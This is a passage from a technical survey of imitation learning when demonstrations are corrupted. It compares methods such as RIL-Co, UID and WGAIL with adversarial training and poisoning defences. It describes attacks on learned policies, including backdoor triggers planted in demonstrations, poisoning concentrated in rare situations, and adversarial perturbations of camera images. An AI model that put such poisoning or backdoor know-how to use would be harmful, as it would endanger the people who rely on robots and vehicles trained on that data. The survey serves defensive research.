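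In these tests, the demonstrations came in equal numbers from an optimal policy and two versions saved earlier in its training. The tasks involved controlling simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and 20% of the pairs had labels. Both methods did much better than GAIL on the same demonstrations. 2IWIL learned faster, while IC-GAIL generally ended with a higher return. GAIL trained on the labelled pairs alone, with the correct weights, did worse than either, which shows that the unlabelled data helped.

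The corruption rate was about 0.67, above the limit of one half that applies without outside information such as these labels. However, the labels came from a classifier that Wu and colleagues had already trained on the demonstrations, not from people. Adding random errors to the scores did little harm in the one task they tried, but a labeller who consistently mistakes fast driving for good driving could do more harm.

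Later comparisons have often given 2IWIL and IC-GAIL cruder labels. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023), for example, gives every pair from a demonstrator the same score, which is that demonstrator's normalised reward. A weak driver's correct braking then scores as low as the driver's mistakes, so such comparisons probably understate what the two methods can do with good labels.

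*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns the confidence scores while it trains the policy. An inner loss fits the policy to the demonstrations weighted by these scores. The method then adjusts the scores to reduce an outer loss, which measures how good the resulting policy is. The outer loss still needs outside information about quality, such as a ranking of a few trajectories. The dataset must also contain useful demonstrations, and the learner's body and environment must respond to actions as the demonstrator's do.

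### Weights from the discriminator

The discriminator and policy can also produce weights without any labels. *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called WGAIL, which starts from the advantage A(s, a), a measure of how much better an action is than the demonstrators' average behaviour in the same state. Weighting each state-action pair by w = exp(A/β) produces a better policy to imitate, and the constant β controls how far this policy moves from the data.

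The learner does not know the advantage because it has no rewards. WGAIL replaces it with log π_data(a|s), the log-probability of the action under the demonstrators' policy. The best discriminator for weighted data then gives

w(s, a) = [(1/D(s, a) − 1)·π(a|s)]^(1/(β+1)),

where π is the learner's policy. Training alternates between calculating these weights and updating the two networks. The formula assumes a nearly optimal discriminator, which Wang and colleagues expect mainly early in training, so they stop updating the weights after a while.

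Replacing the advantage with a log-probability assumes that common actions are good. With an ideal discriminator, the weight is π_data(a|s)^(1/β). For β = 1, the weights in the red-light example are 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating, so braking makes up 0.49/0.58, or 84%, of the weighted data. This raises the chance of braking at ten lights in a row from 3% to about 19%. If 70% of the drivers were reckless, the same weighting would make the learner accelerate 84% of the time.

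The method can work better on real demonstrations than in this example, because good demonstrations often resemble each other while bad ones go wrong in different ways. Wang and colleagues mixed equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two earlier versions of it. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the optimal policy's data received an average weight of 0.587, compared with 0.141 for the better of the earlier versions and 0.007 for the worse one.

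When half the data came from the optimal policy and half from a single earlier version, the Ant trained with WGAIL ran 182 units, compared with 114 for GAIL and 178 for the expert. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, WGAIL ran 190 units, GAIL 85 and the expert 196. WGAIL still did better than GAIL on Ant when a quarter of the data was optimal, but both methods failed at one eighth. WGAIL also did better in four of five Atari games, though Wang and colleagues describe most of the gains as minor and say neither method plays these games well.

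A related method in *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (2021) gives each demonstration a weight of either 0 or 1 during GAIL training, discarding it or keeping it.

### Two classifiers that label data for each other

Tangkaratt and colleagues' method, RIL-Co, uses no quality labels or rule about which actions are common. Like IC-GAIL, it adds non-expert data to the learner's side, but it gets these data from classifiers trained during the game. Its theory shows how a classifier can learn to separate expert from non-expert behaviour when both sides of the comparison contain a mix of the two.

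Let the classifier g give positive scores to pairs it places among the demonstrations and negative scores to pairs it places on the learner's side. A share λ of the learner's side is non-expert data, and the other 1 − λ is the learner's own behaviour. Suppose a share κ of the learner's own behaviour is expert and the rest is non-expert. Expert behaviour then makes up 1 − ε of the demonstrations and κ(1 − λ) of the learner's side.

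The loss must be symmetric, which means that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant c for every score z. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᶻ) has this property, with c = 1. The logistic loss that GAIL uses does not, because its sum grows with the size of z. Let a be the average of ℓ(g) on expert pairs and b the average of ℓ(−g) on non-expert pairs. Symmetry makes the losses for the opposite labels c − a and c − b, and the two sides contribute:

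- (1 − ε)a + ε(c − b) from the demonstrations
- κ(1 − λ)(c − a) + [1 − κ(1 − λ)]b from the learner's side

Adding them gives

[(1 − ε) − κ(1 − λ)]·(a + b) + [ε + κ(1 − λ)]·c.

The last term doesn't depend on the classifier. The sum a + b is the loss of a classifier trained on perfectly separated expert and non-expert data. If the first bracket is positive, minimising the total therefore produces the same classifier as perfect labels would. If the bracket is negative, the result is reversed, and the classifier gives expert behaviour low scores.

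The clean share 1 − ε must be greater than κ(1 − λ). The table shows the first bracket for a clean share of 0.7.

| Expert share of the learner's behaviour (κ) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0, the game is a version of GAIL. It works early in training, but once the learner behaves like the expert more than 70% of the time, its data contain more expert behaviour than the demonstrations do. The classifier then treats expert behaviour as evidence that the data came from the learner, and the reward pushes the policy back towards the mixture in the demonstrations. With λ = 0.5, the bracket stays positive throughout.

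At the end of successful training κ is 1, so the condition becomes λ > ε. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore covers every corruption rate below one half, and the learner does not need to know the actual rate. Tangkaratt and colleagues avoid larger values of λ because these would give even more influence to the added data, which are only guessed to be non-expert.

RIL-Co makes the guesses by pseudo-labelling, which means using a classifier's own predictions as labels. A single classifier would tend to confirm its mistakes, so RIL-Co trains two:

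1. Split the demonstrations into two halves, one for each classifier.
2. Let each classifier pick out the pairs in its own half that look most clearly non-expert.
3. Give these pairs to the other classifier as non-expert examples.
4. Train each classifier on its own half, the examples it received and the learner's recent behaviour.
5. Improve the policy with a reward based on one of the classifiers, and return to step 2.

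The theory assumes that the non-expert examples are correctly labelled. If a share q of them is really expert behaviour, and these mislabelled examples are typical of the expert, the condition becomes 1 − ε > κ(1 − λ) + λq. With a clean share of 0.7, λ = 0.5 and a fully trained learner, up to 40% of the pseudo-labels can be wrong. With a clean share of 0.55, the limit is 10%. The method therefore tolerates few labelling errors near the maximum corruption rate, where the classifiers also have the hardest task.

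#### Is the learner's behaviour a mixture?

Tangkaratt and colleagues justify their assumption about the learner by arguing that an untrained policy usually behaves like a non-expert, a partly trained one like a mixture of non-expert and expert, and a successful one like the expert. This is reasonable if the non-experts are beginners. But if they are skilled drivers who run red lights, an untrained car that swerves into a wall resembles neither group. The classifier can then separate the demonstrations from the learner by detecting swerving, so training does little to make it distinguish careful drivers from reckless ones.

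Using a single number κ also assumes that the learner improves evenly. No single κ describes a learner that has mastered braking in town but still copies the reckless drivers on motorways. The proof also relies heavily on treating the learner as a mixture of expert and non-expert. If the learner can only be such a mixture, and the classifier correctly rewards the expert's behaviour, then κ = 1 is obviously the best choice, but a real policy can find other ways to earn a high score.

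#### Tests at different noise rates

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated walking and running robots. Each dataset contained 10,000 clean state-action pairs from the best saved version of a policy, plus up to 7,500 pairs from five weaker versions. They label the noise rates 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but the actual rates were 0, 0.09, 0.2, 0.33 and 0.43. They never removed any clean data, so the tests show how well the method ignores added bad data, but not how well it works when bad data replaces clean demonstrations.

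At noise rates of 0.2 and above, RIL-Co had the best results overall, while GAIL got worse as the rate rose. At 0 and 0.1, RIL-Co performed about as well as the best of the other methods. GAIL tended to do better with clean data, perhaps because RIL-Co has to label some behaviour as non-expert even when all of it is expert.

Both parts of the method mattered. GAIL with a symmetric loss was less robust than RIL-Co, as expected from the λ = 0 case in the table above. RIL-Co also did worse than the full version when it used a logistic loss or when one classifier labelled its own data.

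VILD, an earlier method, assumes that non-experts choose the expert's action plus Gaussian noise. This assumption fails for weaker policies, which can repeat the same wrong action with very little variation, so VILD performed poorly on their data even at a noise rate of 0.1. VILD did well on Ant data with added Gaussian noise, but RIL-Co ended at about the same level without assuming that form of noise.

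### Subtracting the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations

Weak demonstrations often resemble a learner that is still in training. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use this resemblance in a method called UID. It treats the demonstrations as unlabelled data and supposes that a share m of them looks like the learner's current behaviour. Subtracting this part leaves a remainder for the learner to imitate:

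ρ_remainder = (ρ_data − m·ρ_π) / (1 − m).

The idea comes from positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Here the labelled class is the learner's behaviour. UID's objective is

min over π, max over D, of min{0, E_data[log(1 − D)] − m·E_π[log(1 − D)]} + m·E_π[log D].

The difference inside the braces estimates the discriminator's score on the remainder. The true score cannot be positive because the logarithm of a probability cannot be positive, but an estimate from a limited sample can be. The cap at zero prevents the discriminator from exploiting such errors.

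The red-light example shows how the target changes during training. The demonstrators brake 70% of the time, and m is 0.3.

| How often the learner brakes | How often the remainder brakes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 57% |

A learner that always accelerates gets a perfect target, because the subtraction removes every acceleration from the data. As the learner improves, the subtraction removes more good behaviour and the target gets worse. A learner that always brakes would get a worse target than the original dataset.

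Wang and colleagues prove that the game reaches equilibrium only when the learner copies the whole dataset, including the bad demonstrations. GAIL has the same equilibrium, so any advantage of UID must arise during training, before the players reach it. They compare this to a curriculum in which the learner starts with the good demonstrations and gradually takes in the rest. For robustness, it would be better to stop training before the learner starts copying the bad demonstrations.

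In tests, GAIL's discriminator classified both good and bad demonstrations as demonstrations, whereas UID's could tell many of them apart. As training continued, UID's discriminator became less accurate on the good demonstrations, which reduced the extra reward for imitating them.

#### How much UID helps

The main tests used three MuJoCo robots. One optimal policy and three weaker ones supplied equal amounts of data, giving a corruption rate of 0.75. The weaker policies were either earlier versions of the optimal policy or the optimal policy with random noise added to its actions. The table gives average returns, with p-values for the comparison between UID and GAIL.

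| Robot | Weaker demonstrators | GAIL | UID | 2IWIL | IC-GAIL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Earlier versions | 1,348 | 1,709 | 1,591 | 1,974 | 0.070 |
| HalfCheetah | Earlier versions | 2,282 | 2,569 | 2,704 | 2,779 | 0.0005 |
| Walker2d | Earlier versions | 2,180 | 2,359 | 2,204 | 2,002 | 0.003 |
| Ant | Noisy actions | 2,039 | 2,490 | 2,317 | 1,883 | 0.013 |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy actions | 3,124 | 3,582 | 2,656 | 3,087 | 0.004 |
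| Walker2d | Noisy actions | 2,656 | 3,364 | 2,749 | 2,429 | 0.156 |

UID had a higher average return than GAIL in all six settings, and four of the differences are significant at the 0.05 level. The largest gain, on Walker2d with noisy actions, is not significant. IC-GAIL did better than UID in two settings and 2IWIL did better than UID in one, even though their confidence scores came from the demonstrators' average rewards. Adding UID to WAIL, a variant of GAIL that uses a different measure of distance between distributions, raised WAIL's return by 495 to 1,225 points across the six settings.

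Wang and colleagues also reduced the share of optimal data on Ant from 50% to about 17%. At 50%, WGAIL performed best, and BCND, which weights each action by the previous policy, clearly improved on ordinary cloning. Both methods rely on good behaviour being common enough to stand out, and when less than a quarter of the data was optimal, WGAIL was no better than GAIL and BCND was worse than ordinary cloning. UID still outperformed GAIL as the optimal share fell.

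These results depend partly on the choice of m. Wang and colleagues found that 0.7 usually worked best, though UID also performed fairly well with other values. They argue that UID needs no prior information because m is just a setting. But they compared values of m by the returns they produced, which an imitation learner usually cannot measure.

The last test used ten demonstrations of a robot arm fitting a nut onto a peg, which people had recorded by remote control. Only three had returns high enough to count as optimal. UID performed best of the five methods. The dataset is small and covers a single task, but it contains human mistakes, which differ from those of a half-trained policy.

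### More recent work

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that discriminator scores vary widely as the decision boundary moves during training, which makes the reward unstable. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) aims to make training more stable by using a language model to search for better formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. Stability would not by itself solve the problem of mixed data, because a GAIL learner that reliably reached its equilibrium would still copy the bad demonstrations along with the good ones.

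*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tests ILDE, a method that combines imitation with exploration, on noisy demonstrations of the Atari game BeamRider, with per-step error rates η of up to 0.5. The average score was about 11,500 with no noise and 10,700 with η = 0.5, with no clear trend in between. The expert scored about 1,900. ILDE probably gets much of its skill from exploration, since it scored over five times as much as the expert and did about as well when half the demonstrated actions were random. The experiment covers a single game, so it is weak evidence of how well the imitation part handles noise.

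### Weak demonstrators and deliberate attackers

The experiments with 2IWIL, IC-GAIL, WGAIL, RIL-Co and UID included no deliberate attackers. The bad data came from less trained policies, random noise and, in UID's robot-arm test, human operators. A half-trained robot moves badly most of the time, which gives a discriminator thousands of bad movements to distinguish from good ones. Sabotage could be harder to detect, because an attacker could submit a demonstration that is perfect except for running one red light.

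UID would be a poor defence against such a driver. It subtracts demonstrations that resemble those of a struggling learner. Skilled sabotage doesn't resemble them, so the bad recordings would stay in the remaining data from the start. With 2IWIL, the outcome would depend on whether the labelled part of the data included the decisive moment and whether the labeller recognised it.

An attacker can also concentrate corrupted demonstrations in a rare situation. Suppose 1,000 clean demonstrations include 30 of braking at a red light on a wet road, and the attacker adds 50 of accelerating there. The corruption rate is under 5% for the whole dataset but 62.5% in that situation. GAIL would learn to accelerate at wet red lights 62.5% of the time, and WGAIL with β = 1 would raise this to about 74%.

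A corruption rate of 5% easily meets RIL-Co's condition, so in theory its classifier should reject the accelerations. But the theory also assumes the learner already has correct examples of non-expert behaviour. To supply them, the pseudo-labels would have to identify the 50 attacks among 80 wet-road recordings. If the classifiers went by what most drivers do in those recordings, they would label the 30 careful drivers as non-experts.

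## Training on corrupted examples made by an adversary

RIL-Co has to infer which behaviour is bad. Adversarial training avoids this by having the learner make its own bad examples, so the changes and the original correct actions are known. The adversary is a procedure that the learner's designers run during training as a stand-in for an attacker. It makes small changes to the states or images that the policy receives, but it usually cannot change the actions attached to them.

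### The worst allowed example

The learner solves

min over π, of the average over recorded pairs (s, a), of [max over δ in S, of ℓ(π(s + δ), a)],

where ℓ is the loss and S is the set of allowed changes, such as shifting every pixel by at most 2% of its range. The inner player looks for the change δ that makes the policy most wrong. The outer player then fits the policy to the changed state with the original action a. One update goes as follows:

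1. Draw a batch of recorded state-action pairs.
2. For each state, calculate how the loss changes with each input.
3. Move every input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trim the total change if it leaves S. Repeat a few times.
4. Update the policy so that it gives the recorded action at the changed state.
5. Return to step 1. The policy is now different, so the adversary has to search again.

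An adversary that searches for the worst corruption can do far more damage than random noise of the same size, even to a simple policy. Suppose the steering angle is a weighted sum of the inputs, Σ wᵢsᵢ, and each input can change by at most b. If the policy's error on the clean state is e, the adversary can raise the size of the error to |e| + b·Σ|wᵢ| by pushing every input in its worst direction. Independent random changes drawn uniformly between −b and b mostly cancel, so they typically shift the angle by only b·√(Σwᵢ²/3). For n equal weights, the worst change shifts the angle √(3n) times as much as a typical random one. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 inputs, so the ratio is 252. A real network is not a weighted sum, but the same effect explains why a policy can work under heavy random noise and still fail under a faint pattern.

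The set S must also be small enough that the recorded action stays correct. Suppose an expert brakes whenever a red light is less than 30 metres away and otherwise holds speed. If the adversary can shift the distance reading by up to 5 metres, it can produce a reading of 30 for both a car at 27 metres and a car at 33 metres. The learner then sees the same input with two different actions, and no policy fits both. With a limit of 1 metre, this conflict can occur only for readings between 29 and 31.

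### An expert who answers during the attack

Recorded state-action pairs are enough to train against a perturbation that lasts one step. But over a whole episode, a deceived policy drifts into states that the recordings don't cover, and someone has to supply the correct actions there. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning*, keep an expert available throughout training, as DAgger does. Their method, ARIL, alternates between training an agent and training an adversary. The agent receives a perturbed state at every time step and learns to copy the expert, while the adversary learns to perturb states so that the agent chooses the wrong action. Because the adversary is a trained model, it can reuse what it learned on earlier states.

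The live expert matters most when the attack is physical, because pushing the robot may change the right action, and the expert can supply the new one. If an attacker only falsifies the readings, the right action is still the one for the robot's real state.

Wang and colleagues prove that ARIL can achieve adversarial robustness. In simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it withstood sensory and physical attacks better than other imitation learning methods. Both results concern perturbed states, not demonstrations from a bad expert. The protection also depends on the adversary's skill, since an agent that resists a half-trained adversary may still fail against a better one.

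### Random noise while the expert demonstrates

DART, an older method (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), gets some of the same benefit without an adversary by disturbing the expert's controls during the demonstration. For example, the car may drift left while the driver steers straight. The driver then has to correct it, so the recordings include recoveries that a smooth demonstration would lack.

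DART sets the noise to resemble the learner's own mistakes. After a first batch of demonstrations, it trains a policy and measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. If the steering angle has a root-mean-square error of 2 degrees, the first estimate is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. With several controls, the method also estimates which errors tend to occur together. It then scales the noise up or down to match a guess at the final policy's error, collects more demonstrations and retrains.

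The reasoning rests on a bound. If the loss per step lies between 0 and 1, then over H steps the policy's expected loss on its own trajectories differs from its loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most

H·√(KL/2),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of trajectories is from the noisy expert's. Without noise, a single action that a deterministic expert would never take makes KL infinite. Gaussian noise makes it finite. That is a modest guarantee, because the total loss cannot exceed H anyway, so the bound is informative only when KL is below 2.

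The experiments are more persuasive. On four simulated walking and running robots, DART matched DAgger. On the humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computation. Its disturbances lowered the expert's reward there by only about 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Noise of a fixed size in every direction did poorly. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to push clutter aside and reach a bottle. Behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time, and DART succeeded 79% of the time when its noise had three times the estimated variance. At six times, success fell to 72%, perhaps because the disturbances made the robot too hard for people to control.

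DART's demonstrations visit much the same states as those of the noisy demonstrator described earlier, who executes a random action with probability η. The important difference is that DART trains the policy on labels that record the action the expert intended, without the noise the system added. With an ordinary noisy demonstrator, nobody knows which part of the action was noise.

DART's noise also prepares the policy only for the kinds of mistakes the policy tends to make. An attacker can search for disturbances that the policy and random noise would almost never produce. ARIL trains the policy against such disturbances, but it needs an adversary good enough to find them.

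### When the recorded answer is wrong

DART and ARIL both have a trusted source for the right action, but in a poisoned dataset the attacker may have changed the recorded action. Suppose 10 of 100 demonstrations show a car accelerating towards a red light 20 metres away, and the training adversary can shift the distance reading by 5 metres. The learner then practises accelerating at every reading from 15 to 25 metres, in proportion to the bad demonstrations' share of the data, so adversarial training makes the learned behaviour more robust even when it is wrong.

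*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the approach can work well with a fixed set of demonstrations, but also that it relies heavily on them. The method fine-tunes vision-language-action models against two adversaries. One perturbs the inputs with, for example, dead pixels, a rotated image or a reworded instruction. It favours the kinds of perturbation that have recently raised the loss most, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The other adversary shifts the demonstrated action slightly in the direction that the model fits worst. The training objective assumes that the correct action stays the same when the inputs change.

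In simulation, the full method raised the π₀ model's average success under 17 perturbations from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without perturbations stayed at about 96%. Training on randomly chosen input perturbations gave 61.8%, slightly worse than no special training. With dead pixels, success was 21% without special training, 55% with random perturbations and 94% with the full method. Training did not include external pushes, and success against them rose only from 37% to 41%. On a real arm that had to pick up a bowl, success under perturbation rose from 37.5% to 92.5% with 25 demonstrations, and from 65% to 95% with 100.

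Guo and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a penalty on outliers. The action adversary enlarges the errors on demonstrations that the model fits badly, so they count for more in training. As with distributionally robust optimisation, this helps with difficult cases in clean data but would give a saboteur's actions more influence. The experiments used no corrupted demonstrations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

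### Simulating the poisoner

A learner can also rehearse the poisoning itself. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, did this for image classifiers. The attacker they have in mind wants one particular image, the target, to get a wrong label after training. It makes slight changes to some training images x and solves

min over x, of ℓ(target, wrong label; θ(x)),

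where θ(x) stands for the network that results from training on the changed images. This is harder than perturbing one input, because every change has to be judged by its effect on a whole training run. The attacker in this setting changes only pixels, so a poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog and still has the label "dog".

The defender does not know the real target and invents new ones all the time:

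1. Split each batch at random into images to poison and images to serve as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the first group, with a few steps of a known attack, so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Put the batch back together with all its original labels, and update the network.

The defender has an advantage over a real attacker because it can run the attack on the network it is training. The attack normally takes 250 steps on a substitute network, but five steps were enough in training.

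To make the test fair, Geiping and colleagues let the attackers prepare the poison on networks trained with the same defence. The strongest attack on a network trained from scratch hit its target in 90% of trials without the defence and in none with it. Another attack's success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. The defence also worked against attacks other than the one used in its training.

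Against a third attack, on a network with only its last layer retrained, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 89%. Standard adversarial training gave similar protection but lowered accuracy to 78%. In this test, two filters that remove suspicious images did better than either and stopped every attack with almost no loss of accuracy, though they were given the exact number of poisoned images.

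Triggers were harder to defend against. Geiping and colleagues added a small patch as a trigger to 5% of the training images, and the defender added its own patches during training. The table gives the attack's success rate for two kinds of trigger.

| Patches pasted during training | Trigger is random noise | Trigger is a logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| Random noise | 30% | 66% |
| Optimised to be as harmful as possible | 63% | 80% |
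| Cut from other images | 26% | 26% |

Training on noise patches helped mainly against noise. Training on optimised patches, which should have been the strongest attacks, barely helped. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the worst patch is hard to find, and if the inner player searches badly, the model trains only on weak attacks.

Other groups worked on related defences at about the same time. According to Geiping and colleagues, Tao and colleagues trained against poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy, Li and colleagues identified suspected poison and then trained the network to fit it badly, and Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr generated the poison once in advance, using a fixed network.

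#### Could it work for demonstrations?

No published work appears to have applied simulated poisoning to demonstrations as a defence. Kalra and colleagues used a red square as a trigger to make a simulated car accelerate, but they tested no defence and left the detection and removal of triggers to others.

Their attack is nevertheless a good candidate, because it doesn't change the recorded actions. A learner could paste random patches into frames paired with every action and keep the labels, so that a patch would no longer predict acceleration. The results for image classifiers suggest using patches cut from other frames, since the learner doesn't know what the real trigger looks like. A posture trigger like the one in *State Backdoor* would need different training examples, because a patch can't imitate a robot arm's starting position. That attack also corrupts the recorded movements, so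 keeping the labels would preserve the errors.

The same obstacle applies to Dasgupta's attacks, because they rewrite the pilot's actions, which are the labels, and Geiping and colleagues' loop keeps all the original labels. A learner with a reference set could get around this by corrupting copies of its clean demonstrations. It would have the right action for every corrupted step and could train a detector to recognise the corruption. But the detector would learn to recognise the learner's own kind of corruption, and an adversary may use a different kind.

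### Attackers from outside the training loop

Recent tests show how vulnerable ordinary cloned policies are without adversarial training. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked trained policies from five kinds of behaviour cloning. The attacker adds one fixed pattern, δ, to every camera image, changing each pixel value by at most 6.25% of its range. The attacker computes δ in advance from demonstrations, using the same maximisation as in adversarial training but with a single δ for all images. The table gives success rates on three simulated robot tasks, without and with the pattern.

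| Policy | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| Cloning with a memory of past states (LSTM-GMM) | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit cloning, which searches for the best-scoring action | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy, which refines a random action step by step | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
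| Transformer policy (VQ-BeT) | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Implicit cloning almost never succeeded on two of the tasks even without an attack, so its small drop in success there is weak evidence of robustness. The diffusion policy performed best without an attack, but under attack it failed almost completely on the two harder tasks. Random patterns of the same size left its success at 96% or more on all three tasks. The steering example predicts this gap between random and chosen changes.

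The attacker doesn't need access to the exact network either. A pattern computed on one diffusion policy cut the success rate of separately trained diffusion policies to 0% on the can task and 12% on the nut task, and that of plain cloned policies to 1% and 4%. Kalra and colleagues tested no defences in this study, but they suggest trying adversarial training.

The nearest evidence on how such a defence would fare comes from controllers trained on rewards under safety limits. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that never queries the controller or looks inside it. The attacker uses 20 recordings of safe behaviour and practice in a matching environment to learn a substitute policy, how the robot moves and which states look unsafe. It then calculates changes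 to the sensor readings that should push the substitute into unsafe states, and applies the same changes to the real controller.

The table shows the average safety cost per episode under this attack for controllers trained in different ways. The safety cost is mostly a count of the time steps spent breaking a safety limit.

| Training | Car on a circle | Drone on a circle | Drone in a corridor |
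|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against an attacker that raises reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against an attacker that raises safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| With a penalty for changing its actions under perturbation | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Under random perturbations, the noise-trained and adversarially trained car controllers had costs of 0.1 to 15, compared with 48 for the undefended one. An engineer who tested them only with random noise would have concluded that they were safe. Against the new attack, they did only somewhat better than the undefended car controller. In the corridor, the equivalent drone controllers did worse than the undefended one, but Fan and colleagues tested only one controller per cell, so this result could be specific to those controllers.

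The last row is one of three versions of a penalty that compares the policy's actions on clean and perturbed states. All three reduced the damage from the attack wherever the controller still worked. However, return in the corridor without an attack was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended drone, and one version earned almost nothing there. The penalty can be computed without knowing the correct action, but it only makes the policy consistent, so it would not fix an error learned from poisoned data, such as running red lights.

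These results follow from the general rule that a test measures robustness only against the attackers tried. The worst return in a test is the minimum over those attackers, while the true worst case is the minimum over every attacker the threat model allows. The true worst case can't be higher than the worst return in the test, but the test alone doesn't show how much lower it is. A proof can rule out lower returns from untested attackers, but only for the perturbations it covers.

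A test that repeats the training attack can also miss harm that the defence does elsewhere. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) used an optimised spotlight to reduce a robot policy's success to zero on three sets of simulated tasks. Training with large random changes to colour, brightness and sharpness raised success under the spotlight to about the same level as under normal light. But the policy did equally well on black-and-white images, which showed that it had stopped using colour. When a real arm had to pick the red or the blue ball on request under normal light, success was 49%, compared with 79% without this training, and nine in ten failures involved the wrong ball.

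A large change of hue could turn a red ball blue in the image while the demonstration still reached for it under the instruction "red", so the recorded action was no longer correct. Watanabe and colleagues repeated the training with the hue fixed and everything else free to vary. The arm then succeeded 95% of the time under normal light and 89% under the spotlight. On a second model, which often confused the colours even without this training, fixing the hue gave smaller gains over the first version of the training, within the margin of error.

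## Whether the games converge, and to what

In nearly all of these games, the players train by repeatedly making small improvements against each other. This produces a good policy only if the updates converge, they converge to an equilibrium, and the policy at that equilibrium matches the clean expert's behaviour. Readers can easily mistake a proof of one of these conditions for a proof of all three.

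The adversary in this section is a discriminator or a set of reward weights. It belongs to the training procedure and doesn't represent an attacker.

### Why an equilibrium can exist and training still miss it

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and that the order of play makes no difference to its value:

min over x, max over y, of L(x, y) = max over y, min over x, of L(x, y).

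This is why the engineer who inspected recordings lost nothing by publishing the 80–20 lottery. Later versions of the theorem cover any L that is convex in x and concave in y, as long as both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never above the average of its values at those points, and concave if it is never below.

GAIL meets this condition if the learner chooses an occupancy measure, but not if it chooses action probabilities. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for braking at two red lights in a row, and that one policy always brakes while another never does. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between them averages their occupancy measures and therefore their expected returns, which gives 0.5. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that brakes half the time at each light and earns only 0.25 on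 average. Neural networks add further curvature, so the theorem shows that GAIL has an equilibrium but not that training will find it.

Gradient steps can fail even in a game with no awkward curvature at all. Let f(x, y) = xy, where one player picks x to minimise f and the other picks y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

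x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so after 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far away as when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. If the players take turns instead, as they do in GAIL, they keep circling the equilibrium without spiraling away or converging to it.

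The average of the players' positions stays much closer to the equilibrium. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the players are 1.64 from the equilibrium after 100 steps, but the average of their positions before each step is 0.26 from it. With a fixed step size, the outward spiral eventually carries the average away too. Convergence proofs therefore restrict the players to bounded sets and usually use shrinking steps.

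What makes averaging work is the no-regret property, which also underlies DAgger. Suppose that over T rounds the minimising player's average loss is at most r₁ worse than that of the best single x in hindsight, and the maximising player's average gain is at most r₂ worse than that of the best single y. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies. Because f is convex in x, f(x̄, y) is at most the average of f(xₜ, y), which is at most r₂ above the average value of play. The same argument for the other player shows that f(x, ȳ) is at least that average value minus r₁. Together,

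max over y of f(x̄, y) − min over x of f(x, ȳ) ≤ r₁ + r₂.

The left side is zero only at an equilibrium. Gradient steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t make r₁ and r₂ fall in proportion to 1/√T, so the average strategies approach an equilibrium even if the players' current strategies keep cycling.

Averaging cannot help a player who only responds to the opponent's last move. The learner did this in the cycling 2×2 screening game, and its average loss was 45 points higher than a permanently strict screen would have had against the same attacks. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar problem for a classifier trained to detect an imitator. If the classifier trains only on the imitator's current strategy, the two can cycle indefinitely, with the classifier losing every time. The article suggests using multiplicative weights, a simple no-regret rule, instead.

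### An adversary who chooses the reward

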